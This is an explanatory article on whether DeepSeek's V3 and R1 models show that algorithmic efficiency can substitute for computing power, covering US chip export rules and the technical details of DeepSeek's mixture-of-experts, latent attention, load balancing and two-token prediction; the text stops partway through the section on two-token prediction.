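# DeepSeek's low-cost models and whether better algorithms can replace computing power

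## What the test is and the chip rules it ran under

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that develops large language models, the artificial intelligence (AI) systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 as a subsidiary of High-Flyer, a hedge fund he co-founded in 2015 that uses machine learning to trade. DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, in December 2024. On January 20, 2025, it released R1, which builds on V3 and writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In DeepSeek's own tests, published in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 came close to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then leading models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek put the cost of chip time for V3's final training run at $5.576 million. By January 27, DeepSeek's app had passed ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, according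 to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI chips, lost more than $600 billion in market value in a single day.

The alarm was about chips. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales of the most powerful chips to China, on the assumption that advanced AI needs large numbers of them. Many commentators took V3 and R1 as proof that better algorithms can make up for the missing chips. That would be substitution, which means using better algorithms to reach a result that would otherwise have needed more computing power.

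DeepSeek could draw on High-Flyer's resources, though. High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by mid-2022, when the A100 was the best AI chip on the market, and had spent about $180 million on two data centers. CSIS notes that only four other companies in China owned that many A100s, all of them large technology firms. DeepSeek had plenty of chips by almost any standard except that of the leading American laboratories.

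### How to measure the computing power behind a model

A language model consists of parameters, numbers that training adjusts little by little, and it reads text as tokens, fragments about the length of a short word. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that go into this adjustment. For each token the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations. Training then works backward through the network to find out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much, so four operations more. Hence the usual rule of thumb:

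training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

The rule counts only active parameters, which matters for DeepSeek because V3 is a mixture of experts, a network that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If all 671 billion parameters had been active, the total would have been eighteen times as large.

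The rule is approximate. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek engineers, gives about 250 billion operations per token for V3, compared with 222 billion under the rule. Most of the difference is probably due to attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones, because the number of operations in that step also grows with the length of the text. The paper gives 2,448 billion operations per token for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model in which every parameter is active. That is almost ten times V3's figure.

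Laboratories pay for machine time rather than for operations. AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, and a GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour. Training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips. Pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns from the 14.8 trillion tokens, took 2.664 million of these. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips.

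Converting operations to GPU-hours also requires the chip's peak rate, which is the most arithmetic it can do in a second, and its utilization, which is the share of that peak used for the model's own calculations.

GPU-hours = training compute ÷ (peak rate per second × utilization × 3,600)

Utilization never comes near 100 percent, because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. The published totals for V3 imply about 340 trillion useful operations per second on each chip. The utilization figure depends on which peak this is compared with. The H800 peaks at roughly 990 trillion with 16-bit numbers, which puts utilization at about 35 percent. But V3 did most of its heavy multiplication in FP8, an 8-bit format with twice the peak, and by that measure utilization was 17 percent.

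A training run can take fewer GPU-hours for reasons unrelated to how well the model learns, such as chips with a higher peak speed, a more compact number format, or software that keeps the chips busier. Algorithmic efficiency refers only to how little training compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. If an older method needs 9 × 10²⁴ operations to reach a test score and a newer one needs 3 × 10²⁴, the newer one is three times as efficient at that score. The ratio may well be different at another score or on a much larger model.

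Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a reference method. A laboratory can triple it by running three times as many operations or by finding a method that needs a third as many, and in practice laboratories do both. The research institute Epoch AI has estimated, in figures that CSIS cites, that algorithmic improvements multiply effective compute by 3 per year and growth in computing resources multiplies it by 4.6, for a combined factor of 13.8. These rates are the baseline for judging any claim about DeepSeek. On Epoch's estimate, a model that needs a third of the compute of one from a year earlier reflects only the usual pace of algorithmic progress.

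### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

The Department of Commerce issued the first American rule on AI chips on October 7, 2022, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The department justified the rule by China's military modernization and wanted to hinder uses such as weapons design and surveillance. A chip needed a license for export to China if it met both of two conditions. The first was that its links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. The second was a score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits per operation. At 16 bits, a chip reaches that score with 300 trillion operations per second. The bureau reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial, so the rule amounted to a ban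 on chips that met both conditions.

Those thresholds were just below the A100's specifications, and Nvidia's next chip, the H100, far exceeded them. Government sources told CSIS that American officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a much weaker chip from 2017. The officials also assumed that Nvidia would need years to develop a new product that stayed below one of the two thresholds. They did not know that Nvidia's chips contain tiny electrical fuses, which, together with spare circuits, let the company switch off faulty parts after manufacture. Nvidia blew fuses on A100s to slow the links between chips without slowing their arithmetic, and sold the result in China as the A800. The H800, the corresponding version of the H100, required some minor re-engineering in addition to blown fuses.

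| Chip | Peak rate at 16 bits (trillion operations per second) | Links between chips (gigabytes per second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Score under the rules | Position in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 900 | 3.35 | about 15,800 | never legally on sale |
| H800 | 989 | 400 | 3.35 | about 15,800 | legal until late 2023 |
| H20 | 148 | 900 | 4.0 | about 2,370 | made to fit under the 2023 rule |

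The H800's arithmetic performance was more than three times the threshold. The chip was still legal because the rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, and its links ran at 400 gigabytes per second, below the threshold of 600. Zhao and colleagues also mention a cut to its speed on 64-bit calculations, which matter for physical simulations but hardly at all for language models.

Slow links lower utilization because thousands of chips have to exchange intermediate results throughout a training run, and a chip does no useful work while it waits for another's results. DeepSeek could recover some of that loss through engineering. It put eight network cards into each server to make up for part of the missing bandwidth, and during training it avoided tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits the calculations of a single layer across several chips and needs very fast links between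 them. Skilled engineering thus made an H800 considerably more useful than regulators had intended.

Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not act until October 17, 2023. In the meantime, Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion, including sales of some chips of little use for AI. Smugglers had almost no business in those months because the legal chips were good enough.

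The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) dropped link speed as a criterion. The department had come to believe that the chips Nvidia made for China could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Under the new test, a data-center chip needs a license if its score is at least 4,800, regardless of link speed, or if its score is at least 1,600 and its performance density (the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters) is at least 5.92. A middle band of weaker chips requires advance notice to the government. The department also extended the license requirement to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The full text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), took effect on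 November 17, 2023, and ended legal sales of the H800. Chinese data centers kept the H800s they already had.

Nvidia responded with the H20. Under the thresholds CSET lists, a data-center chip is exempt from even the notice requirement if its score is below 2,400 and its density is below 3.2. The H20 falls just under both limits, with a score of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9. It has about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic power, but the same link speed and faster memory. This makes it poor for training but useful for running a finished model, because a model that writes an answer token by token spends most of its time fetching stored numbers from memory and does little arithmetic on each. Later rules changed the H20's status again.

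Neither rule covered rented computing power, so Chinese companies could keep using advanced chips in foreign data centers, and many did. Washington later announced a license requirement for renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients, The Korea Times reported in *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

### Three claims that the debate ran together

When commentators said in early 2025 that DeepSeek had shown chips to matter less, they could mean any of the following:

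1. The efficiency claim: developers can reach a given capability with less compute than before.
2. The catch-up claim: a laboratory that is short of compute can match one that has more, at the same date.
3. The policy claim: export controls on chips therefore do not work.

None of these claims follows from the one before it, though people treated them as if they did, and they need different evidence.

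Testing the efficiency claim requires two models of about equal ability, the training compute of both, and some way to tell how much of the difference in compute comes from better methods rather than from better data or the outputs of other companies' models. V3 and R1 are the models most relevant to this claim. DeepSeek published V3's parameters, tokens and GPU-hours and made the model available for download, so outsiders could check its ability. According to CSIS, American university researchers soon reproduced some of the results in the V3 and R1 papers. There is little serious doubt that developers can now reach the same ability with less compute, and this was already clear before DeepSeek. The open questions are how large V3's gain was and how much of it was ahead of the trend.

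The catch-up claim is much harder to support because it compares two laboratories at one moment. Supporting it requires knowing the compute of both and comparing their best models on the same date, including any the richer laboratory has finished but not released. It also requires a reason why the richer laboratory could not use the same methods. A laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute needs methods ten times as efficient to draw level, which means a lead of about two years in algorithms at Epoch's factor of 3 per year. If both laboratories' methods are equally good, and effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor of 13.8 a year, the smaller laboratory reaches each level about ten and a half months after the larger one. This rough arithmetic treats effective compute as the only thing that counts, but it shows how a laboratory can make impressive gains in efficiency and still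 trail by most of a year.

According to CSIS, DeepSeek had built models broadly comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024. Such a model released in December would be a few months behind, though observers may reasonably call it a match because that delay makes little difference to most users. DeepSeek also described its methods in detail, and American laboratories could apply them to far larger clusters, so any lead it had in algorithms was unlikely to last.

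Defenders of the policy claim would have to show that Chinese laboratories are about as far along as they would have been without the controls, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them. They would also have to say what the controls were for. If the aim was to keep China from building any strong language model, V3 counts heavily against the controls. If the aim was to limit how many such models China can train and run, or how soon, one good model is weak evidence of whether the controls worked.

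The legal scholar Angela Zhang argues that the restrictions spurred Chinese firms to innovate. CSIS replies that every leading laboratory, including High-Flyer, was already pursuing efficiency, and that the proper question is how much further China would have got with free access to chips. The reply is sound, but nobody knows how much further that would have been, so supporters of the controls can't prove that the controls worked either. CSIS's suggestion that China might already be ahead of the United States without them is a guess.

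Zhao and colleagues write that the network they designed for V3's training could in theory have connected 16,384 GPUs, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" held it to just over 2,000. Liang said in July 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Both sources had a motive to emphasize their handicaps, but their statements suggest that the controls were hindering the company. But by DeepSeek's account, V3 ran on H800s, which the 2022 rule allowed. V3's success is therefore evidence against the original version of that rule, which Washington had rewritten fourteen months before V3 came out.

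## The designs DeepSeek built before V3 (January to mid-2024)

Two of the main sources of V3's efficiency were public well before its release. DeepSeek described its version of mixture of experts in January 2024, and in May it released DeepSeek-V2, which combined that design with a new form of attention called multi-head latent attention (MLA). V2 has 236 billion parameters, of which 21 billion are active for any one token. V3 used both designs in a larger model. Shortly after Nvidia's shares fell, Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025) wrote in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* that V3's architecture was not "an out-of-the-blue breakthrough", though they acknowledged the benefit of hindsight.

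Mixture of experts reduces the arithmetic for each token, which makes training cheaper. MLA reduces the memory that a trained model needs while it generates an answer.

### How a mixture of experts works

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two parts each. The first part, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. The second, a feed-forward network, then transforms each token's vector (the list of numbers that represents the token at that point) separately. In a dense model, every token passes through all of every feed-forward network. A mixture of experts replaces the single feed-forward network in a layer with several, called experts, and adds a small router that picks a few of them for each token.

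The router holds one vector eᵢ for each expert. It multiplies the token's vector u by each eᵢ and converts the results into scores sᵢ that add up to 1. The K experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score:

output = u + Σ sᵢ × FFNᵢ(u), summed over the K chosen experts

With 16 experts and K = 2, the layer has the parameters of 16 networks but does the arithmetic of two. Training adjusts the router along with the rest of the model, so nobody decides what each expert is for. The router chooses experts afresh for every token in every layer, so popular accounts of one expert for mathematics and another for code are misleading.

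Routers have a tendency to collapse. If a few experts get most of the tokens early on, they improve fastest and attract still more, while the others learn little. Developers usually add a penalty to the training objective that grows when tokens pile up on a few experts. Too strong a penalty makes the model worse, because it sends tokens to experts that suit them less well. (V3 later did almost without it.)

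This approach predates DeepSeek. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced DeepSeek's version, traces the idea to work by Jacobs and others in 1991. Noam Shazeer and colleagues brought it to language modeling in 2017, using an older kind of network than the transformer. Google later used it in very large transformers, with two experts per token in GShard and one in Switch Transformer. In January 2024, the same month as DeepSeek's paper, the French company Mistral described Mixtral, another language model with experts.

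### Smaller experts and shared experts

Dai and colleagues saw two weaknesses in designs like GShard. With only 8 or 16 experts, each expert receives many unrelated kinds of tokens and has to store knowledge about all of them in the same parameters. Several experts also end up learning the same things, because processing nearly every token requires some common knowledge.

DeepSeek addressed the first problem by cutting each expert into m smaller ones and activating m times as many. Total parameters and arithmetic stay the same, but the router can choose from far more combinations. Choosing 2 experts out of 16 allows 120 combinations. If each expert is cut into four, the router chooses 8 out of 64, which allows about 4.4 billion.

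To address the second problem, they set aside a few experts that every token uses and reduced the number of routed experts per token to keep the amount of computation constant. Dai and colleagues credit the prototype of these shared experts to a 2022 paper by Rajbhandari and others, which introduced Microsoft's DeepSpeed-MoE system. They say the earlier team adopted it for engineering reasons, whereas DeepSeek wanted the routed experts to specialize.

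Later theory supports that reasoning. In *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) find that shared experts extract the structure common to all inputs, so routed experts only have to learn the rest. They also prove, for a simplified model in which each expert always returns the same value, that a fixed number of active experts can approximate any bounded continuous function if the total number of experts can grow. This gives some theoretical backing for adding experts without adding arithmetic. It offers little guidance on how many experts a real model needs, because their error bound shrinks extremely slowly when the input has thousands of dimensions, as in a language model.

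### What the experiments found

Dai and colleagues first trained several small models on the same 100 billion tokens. They measured each model's loss on the Pile, a public collection of texts. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

| Model | Expert parameters, total (billions) | Expert parameters, active (billions) | Operations per 2,000 tokens (trillions) | Loss |
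|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small dense model | 0.12 | 0.12 | 2.9 | 2.060 |
| Switch Transformer type | 1.89 | 0.12 | 2.9 | 1.881 |
| GShard type | 1.89 | 0.24 | 4.3 | 1.867 |
| GShard type, experts 1.5 times as large | 2.83 | 0.35 | 5.8 | 1.808 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 1.89 | 0.24 | 4.3 | 1.808 |
| Large dense model | 1.89 | 1.89 | 24.6 | 1.806 |

The last three models reach nearly the same loss, so their compute can be compared directly. The dense model needs 24.6 trillion operations and the larger GShard-type model needs 5.8 trillion, 4.2 times fewer. DeepSeek's changes lower the figure to 4.3 trillion, a further factor of about 1.35. Most of the reduction in this test therefore came from sparsity itself, which Google had published years before. The factor of 4.2 is probably too high, because Dai and colleagues built the large dense model to mark the best result a mixture of experts of that total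 size could achieve, and another dense model might have reached the same loss with less compute. DeepSeek's own contribution seemed to grow with model size, as a version with 13.3 billion parameters clearly beat a GShard-type model with 19.8 billion.

Further tests measured the two changes separately. Adding one shared expert to the GShard design improved most scores, and cutting the experts into two and then four pieces improved the overall result each time. The number of shared experts hardly mattered, with losses of 1.808, 1.806 and 1.811 for one, two and four. When Dai and colleagues switched off the shared expert in a finished model and activated one more routed expert instead, the loss jumped from 1.808 to 2.414. They take this as proof that routed experts cannot replace the shared one, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the routed experts had always trained with the shared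 expert present. A more telling result is that a model trained from scratch with only three routed experts active per token still beat the GShard design while using half the active expert parameters.

The next model, DeepSeekMoE 16B, was meant for use. It has 16.4 billion parameters, of which 2.8 billion are active, and each token passes through 2 shared experts and 6 of 64 routed ones. DeepSeek trained it on 2 trillion tokens from the same corpus as its dense 7B model, so differences in data can't explain the differences in their results. The sparse model needed 40.5 percent of the dense model's operations and predicted text slightly better. It also recalled facts better, scoring 64.8 percent against 59.7 on TriviaQA. But it scored 45.0 percent against 48.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many school and university subjects, and trailed by four to five points on two similar exams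 in Chinese. Dai and colleagues also report that it beat Meta's LLaMA2 7B on most tests with 39.6 percent of the operations. That comparison is less informative about architecture because DeepSeek's corpus was richer in mathematics and code.

At the largest scale, DeepSeek trained a 145-billion-parameter version on 245 billion tokens and compared it with DeepSeek 67B, its largest dense model, trained on the same amount of data. The sparse model reached a loss of 1.876, against 1.905 for the dense model, with 28.5 percent of the operations. A version with half as many experts active reached 1.888 with 18.2 percent. A GShard-type model of similar size, using a similar amount of computation, reached only 1.961, so at this scale the sparse design beat the dense one only with DeepSeek's changes. But the dense model was easy to beat because it had received fewer than four tokens per parameter,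 while DeepSeek's 7B model had received almost 300. The sparse model again scored lower on MMLU, at 39.4 percent against 45.1.

DeepSeek ran all of these tests itself, and they measure savings in operations, which overstate the savings in GPU-hours. Dai and colleagues kept all of a layer's experts on one chip for the small models and the 16B model. A larger model has to spread its experts across many chips and send each token's vector to its experts and back. According to Epoch AI, this is the main reason mixtures of experts are considerably less efficient in practice than their operation counts suggest. Sparsity therefore makes a laboratory more dependent on fast links between chips, and the H800's links were weak. It also does not reduce the memory that the parameters occupy. V3's parameters take up 671 gigabytes even at one byte each.

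DeepSeek accepted these drawbacks and made each model sparser than the last. About 17 percent of the parameters were active in DeepSeekMoE 16B, 9 percent in V2 and 5.5 percent in V3.

### Why attention needed a new design

Dai and colleagues attributed the weak multiple-choice scores to the 16B model's small number of attention parameters, about 0.5 billion against 2.5 billion in the dense 7B model. A variant of the 7B model with a less resource-intensive form of attention had also struggled on this kind of test. V2 may have retained some of the weakness. In tests published later in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, V2 led Alibaba's dense Qwen2.5 72B on TriviaQA by 80.0 percent to 71.9 but trailed it on MMLU by 78.4 to 85.0. The two models had different training data, so the architecture may not be the cause. Still, DeepSeek had reason to look for an attention design that used few resources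 and lost as little accuracy as possible.

Attention gives each token three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. To process a new token, the model compares that token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, turns the results into weights, and takes the weighted average of those tokens' values. Each layer does this in parallel in many units called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. V3 has 128 heads per layer, with vectors of 128 numbers.

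The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change while the model writes, so it stores them in a KV cache and reads them back for each new token. With standard multi-head attention, V3 would have to store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers for every token in every layer. Reading the cache takes far longer than the arithmetic. Zadouri, Strauss and Dao (2025) calculate in *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* that standard attention performs about one operation per byte it reads, while an H100 could perform about 295 in the time it takes to load that byte.

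Two earlier designs, multi-query attention and grouped-query attention, shrink the cache by having attention heads share keys and values. The survey *Key, Value, Compress* (2025) credits the first to Shazeer and the second to Ainslie and colleagues. In multi-query attention, all heads share a single set of keys and values, which shrinks the cache the most but lowers quality and can make training unstable, according to *Grouped Value Attention* (2026). Grouped-query attention divides the heads into groups, each with its own set. With a modest number of groups, Ainslie and colleagues came close to the quality of standard attention and the speed of multi-query attention.

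### How MLA compresses the cache

MLA keeps separate keys and values for every head but does not store them. It stores one short vector, the latent, from which the model could rebuild them. For a token with the vector h, which has 7,168 numbers in V3, the steps are:

1. Compress: c = W_down × h. This yields the latent c, with 512 numbers.
2. Expand: keys = W_key × c and values = W_value × c. Each product has 16,384 numbers, or 128 for each of the 128 heads.
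3. Add position: r = RoPE(W_pos × h). This yields one extra key of 64 numbers, which all heads share.
4. Join: the full key of each head consists of its own 128 numbers followed by the 64 numbers of r.

Training adjusts all four matrices together with the rest of the model, so the compression keeps the information that attention uses. The model caches only c and r.

Rebuilding thousands of keys for every new token would take a great deal of arithmetic, but the model can avoid it. A head with query q compares it with an earlier token by computing q · (W_key × c), where W_key now means the part of the matrix that belongs to this head. This equals (W_keyᵀ × q) · c, so the model can transform the query once and compare it with the stored latents directly. Similarly, it can apply W_value once, after taking the weighted average of the latents, instead of applying it to each latent. Engineers call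 this absorption because the expansion matrices become part of other calculations.

Absorption is also why position needs its own key. RoPE (rotary position embedding) rotates the numbers in queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position in the text, so the model can account for the distance between tokens. If the model rotated the expanded keys, a different rotation for each position would come between q and W_key, and no single transformed query would work for all earlier tokens. *Compressed Convolutional Attention* (2025) gives the same explanation for the separate position heads. DeepSeek also compresses the queries, to 1,536 numbers in V3, but this only saves memory during training because queries are never cached.

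With V3's 61 layers and two bytes per number, the different kinds of attention would need the following amounts of memory for a text of 128,000 tokens, about the longest that V3 accepts:

| Attention type | Numbers stored per token and layer | Cache for 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 | 512 GB |
| Grouped-query, 8 groups | 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 | 32 GB |
| Multi-query | 2 × 128 = 256 | 4 GB |
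| MLA | 512 + 64 = 576 | 9 GB |

MLA stores 57 times less data than standard attention. Grouped-query attention, which was already in wide use by 2024, stores 16 times less, so MLA improves on it by a factor of 3.6.

The published figures for whole models match this arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues give 70 kilobytes of cache per token for V3, 327 for Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen and Llama use grouped-query attention, and their caches are larger partly because the models have more layers. V2 already stored a latent of 512 numbers plus 64 for position, which comes to 69,120 bytes per token according to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026).

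### Whether MLA costs quality

DeepSeek claims that MLA performs about as well as standard attention. The V2 paper also reported ablations, which change one component and keep the rest fixed, in which MLA did significantly better than both grouped-query and multi-query attention. Epoch AI, which reproduces those results, is unsure how far to trust them but thinks MLA may have contributed to the quality of V3.

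Zadouri and colleagues at Princeton, who were developing variants of their own, tested MLA independently. They trained models of four sizes, from 183 million to 1.47 billion parameters, on up to 50 billion tokens, and compared their perplexity, a measure derived from the loss for which lower is also better. MLA had lower perplexity than standard attention at every size. Compared with grouped-query attention with four groups, it was better at the two smaller sizes (16.32 against 16.58, and 12.56 against 12.92) and slightly worse at the two larger ones (11.36 against 11.34, and 10.26 against 10.20). The largest MLA model also had the lowest average score on seven standard tests, at 59.1 percent, against 60.2 for grouped-query attention and 60.1 for standard attention.

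These results support DeepSeek's claim that the compression does little harm. They don't confirm a significant advantage over grouped-query attention, and MLA compared less favorably as the models got larger. But the differences at the larger sizes are small enough that they could be due to chance, and V2 is more than a hundred times as large as the largest model in the Princeton test.

MLA can also save less memory in practice. When several chips divide the attention heads among them, each chip needs the entire latent, so every chip stores a full copy of the cache. With grouped-query attention, each chip stores only the keys and values for its own heads. Zadouri and colleagues calculate that with four chips, MLA uses about as much memory per chip as grouped-query attention with eight groups. Operators can avoid duplicating the cache by giving each chip different users' requests, which works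 well for a busy service but less well when requests are few or vary greatly in length.

### Cheaper training and cheaper answers

MLA makes little difference to the compute needed for pre-training. The whole training text is available from the start, so the model computes the keys and values for all positions in one pass and does not need a cache. DeepSeek describes MLA as a way to make inference (running the finished model) efficient, and DeepSeekMoE as a way to make training economical. Algorithmic efficiency refers to training compute, so MLA adds to it only to the extent that it makes a model better at the same compute, and there is little evidence that it does. Reinforcement learning is a partial exception, because the model has to write long answers during training. This became important with R1.

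Sparsity lowers the number of operations in both training and use. V2 has 21 billion active parameters and DeepSeek 67B has 67.4 billion, so V2 needed about 31 percent as many operations for each training token, by the usual rule of thumb that operations scale with active parameters. The reduction in GPU-hours would have been smaller because GPUs holding different experts have to exchange data.

MLA reduces memory traffic but requires more arithmetic. In the absorbed form, each head compares vectors of 576 numbers instead of 128. Epoch AI estimates that attention in V3 takes as much arithmetic as all the active parameters once the text reaches about 5,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 for Meta's Llama 3 70B. The extra arithmetic is worthwhile on an H800 because all 128 heads use the same latent as both key and value, so the chip performs about 256 operations for each byte it reads, close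 to its maximum of 295.

On the H20, by contrast, arithmetic is the bottleneck, because the chip's specifications allow only about 37 operations per byte. *GQLA* (Meng and Pan, 2026) modifies MLA so that the same model can also run in a grouped form, which uses a larger cache but less arithmetic. On eight chips of a later H20 version, the grouped form produced 22 to 35 percent more output than the absorbed one. DeepSeek designed MLA during the H800 period, and it suits that chip better than the H20, which Nvidia was allowed to sell in China afterwards.

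## How DeepSeek-V3 was trained and what was new in it (December 2024)

V3 kept the two designs DeepSeek had tested in V2 and was almost three times as large. DeepSeek also added a new way of keeping experts evenly loaded, a training objective of predicting the next two tokens, 8-bit arithmetic, and software that lets chips exchange data while they calculate. It introduced the balancing method and the training objective to get a better model from the same training compute. The 8-bit arithmetic and the communication software shorten the time the chips need for the same number of operations.

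### The training run

V3 has 61 layers. All but the first three contain one shared expert and 256 routed experts, and the router picks 8 of the 256 for each token. By Epoch AI's count, routed experts hold 653 billion of the 671 billion parameters, which is why only 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek pre-trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens in a little under two months, using 2,048 H800s. After an initial ramp-up, each training step covered 15,360 passages of about 4,000 tokens. A step of that size took about 20 seconds, according to Zhao and colleagues, and the whole run needed about 240,000 of them.

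No single chip can hold 671 billion parameters, so DeepSeek split the model in two ways. It used pipeline parallelism to divide the layers into 16 consecutive stages, each on a separate group of chips. Within each stage, it used expert parallelism to spread each layer's 256 experts over 64 chips in eight servers, four experts to a chip. As a result, nearly every token has to travel to other chips and back in almost every layer.

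The stages after pre-training were short. Extending the longest text the model accepts from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens took 119,000 GPU-hours. Post-training, which turned the raw text predictor into a chatbot, took 5,000. For mathematics, programming and logic problems, post-training used answers derived from an internal version of R1. Restarting from an earlier saved copy of a model wastes chip time, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the run never became unstable enough to require this.

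DeepSeek also changed the training data, raising the share of mathematics and code and covering more languages than it had for V2. The technical report doesn't test how much this helped, so we can't tell from V3's lead over V2 or other companies' models what any one technique contributed. Ablations, which compare models trained with and without a technique, are better evidence. Full-size ablations would have taken too much compute, so DeepSeek ran them on a small model of about 16 billion parameters and a larger one of about 230 billion, then combined the techniques in a single full-size run. By the usual rule of thumb, the twelve training runs behind the published comparisons took nearly a fifth as much compute as V3 itself, if each was a separate run. The reported total of 2.788 million GPU-hours excludes these runs.

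### Balancing the experts with a bias

When a router favors a few experts in a model spread over many chips, it also wastes time, because the other chips have to wait for the one with the most popular experts. The penalty that developers usually add to prevent this has the form:

penalty = α × Σ fᵢ × Pᵢ

Here fᵢ measures how many tokens expert i receives, Pᵢ is its average score, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A small α leaves the load uneven, and a large α makes the model worse.

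Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, replaced the penalty with a bias, which is one extra number bᵢ for each expert. It starts at zero. The router picks the experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ, where sᵢ is the expert's score for the token. After each training step, the software adjusts the biases:

bᵢ ← bᵢ + u × sign(average load − load of expert i)

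Each expert's bias falls by u if the expert received more than its fair share of tokens and rises by u if it received less, however large the difference. DeepSeek set u to 0.001 for V3 and froze the biases for the last 500 billion tokens of training. Wang and colleagues also tried adjustments proportional to the imbalance, which balanced the load slightly better but did not improve the model.

Suppose a layer has four experts and each token goes to two of them. For one token the scores are 0.70 for expert A, 0.61 for B, 0.60 for C and 0.30 for D, so the token goes to A and B. If A and B receive more tokens than average in every batch, their biases fall by 0.001 per step while those of C and D rise by the same amount. After six steps, B's score plus its bias is 0.604 and C's is 0.606, so the same token now goes to A and C. The bias only affects which experts are chosen. The layer still weights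 their outputs by the original scores, so A counts for 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.60), or 54 percent, and C for 46 percent.

The rule uses the load of earlier batches to avoid leaking information about the text the model is supposed to predict. An older method, Expert Choice, balances the load perfectly by letting each expert pick a fixed number of tokens. But a later token can then push an earlier one out of an expert, so the treatment of the earlier token reveals something about the text that follows. Wang and colleagues calculate that a model with nine layers of 16 experts could leak about 50 bits per token this way, enough to identify the next token.

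They tested the bias on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Replacing the penalty with the bias lowered perplexity from 9.56 to 9.50 in the smaller model and from 7.97 to 7.92 in the larger. Balance improved far more. In the smaller model, the busiest expert in a layer received on average 72 percent more than its fair share with the penalty and 4 percent more with the bias. DeepSeek repeated the comparison on its 230-billion-parameter test model. Scores rose from 70.7 to 74.5 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 40.2 to 46.3 on HumanEval, a programming test, but fell from 68.3 to 67.2 on MMLU.

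A further experiment casts doubt on the explanation for these gains. Wang and colleagues attributed them to the absence of a penalty that interferes with learning. DeepSeek later tried a penalty that evens out the load over a whole batch rather than within each text. In models with 1 billion parameters, the penalty on each text gave a loss of 2.258, while the bias and the batch-wide penalty both gave 2.253. In models with 3 billion parameters, the figures were 2.085 for the penalty on each text and 2.080 for both alternatives. The benefit therefore seems to come from letting a single text use the experts unevenly, so that some can specialize in code, for example. A penalty can achieve that too. (V3 itself kept a very weak penalty on individual texts to prevent extreme cases.)

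The gain is also small in terms of compute. The loss fell by about 0.2 percent. In the DeepSeekMoE tests, a GShard-type model with larger experts and about 35 percent more arithmetic had a loss 3 percent lower. At that rate, the bias is equivalent to perhaps 2 percent more training compute, although the mathematics and programming scores suggest somewhat more.

Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University published the idea four months before V3, although *Binary-Integer-Programming Based Algorithm for Expert Load Balancing in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2025) dates it to V3. Researchers still use it. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) takes V3's routing as its test case and studies Muon, a method of adjusting parameters that differs from the one DeepSeek used for V3.

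### Predicting two tokens at each position

A language model normally learns by predicting the next token at each position in a text. V3 also learned to predict the one after it. At position i, the main model produces a vector from which it predicts token i+1. An extra module, which consists mainly of one more transformer layer, combines this vector with the actual token i+1 and predicts token i+2. The training loss becomes:

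loss = next-token loss + λ × second-token loss

During training, DeepSeek-V3 used an extra module to predict one token beyond the next one. Each text provides more feedback this way, and DeepSeek suggests that the model may also learn to plan ahead. DeepSeek set λ, the weight of this extra prediction in the training loss, to 0.3 for the first 10 trillion tokens and to 0.1 after that. The main model works without the module, so operators can discard it after training.

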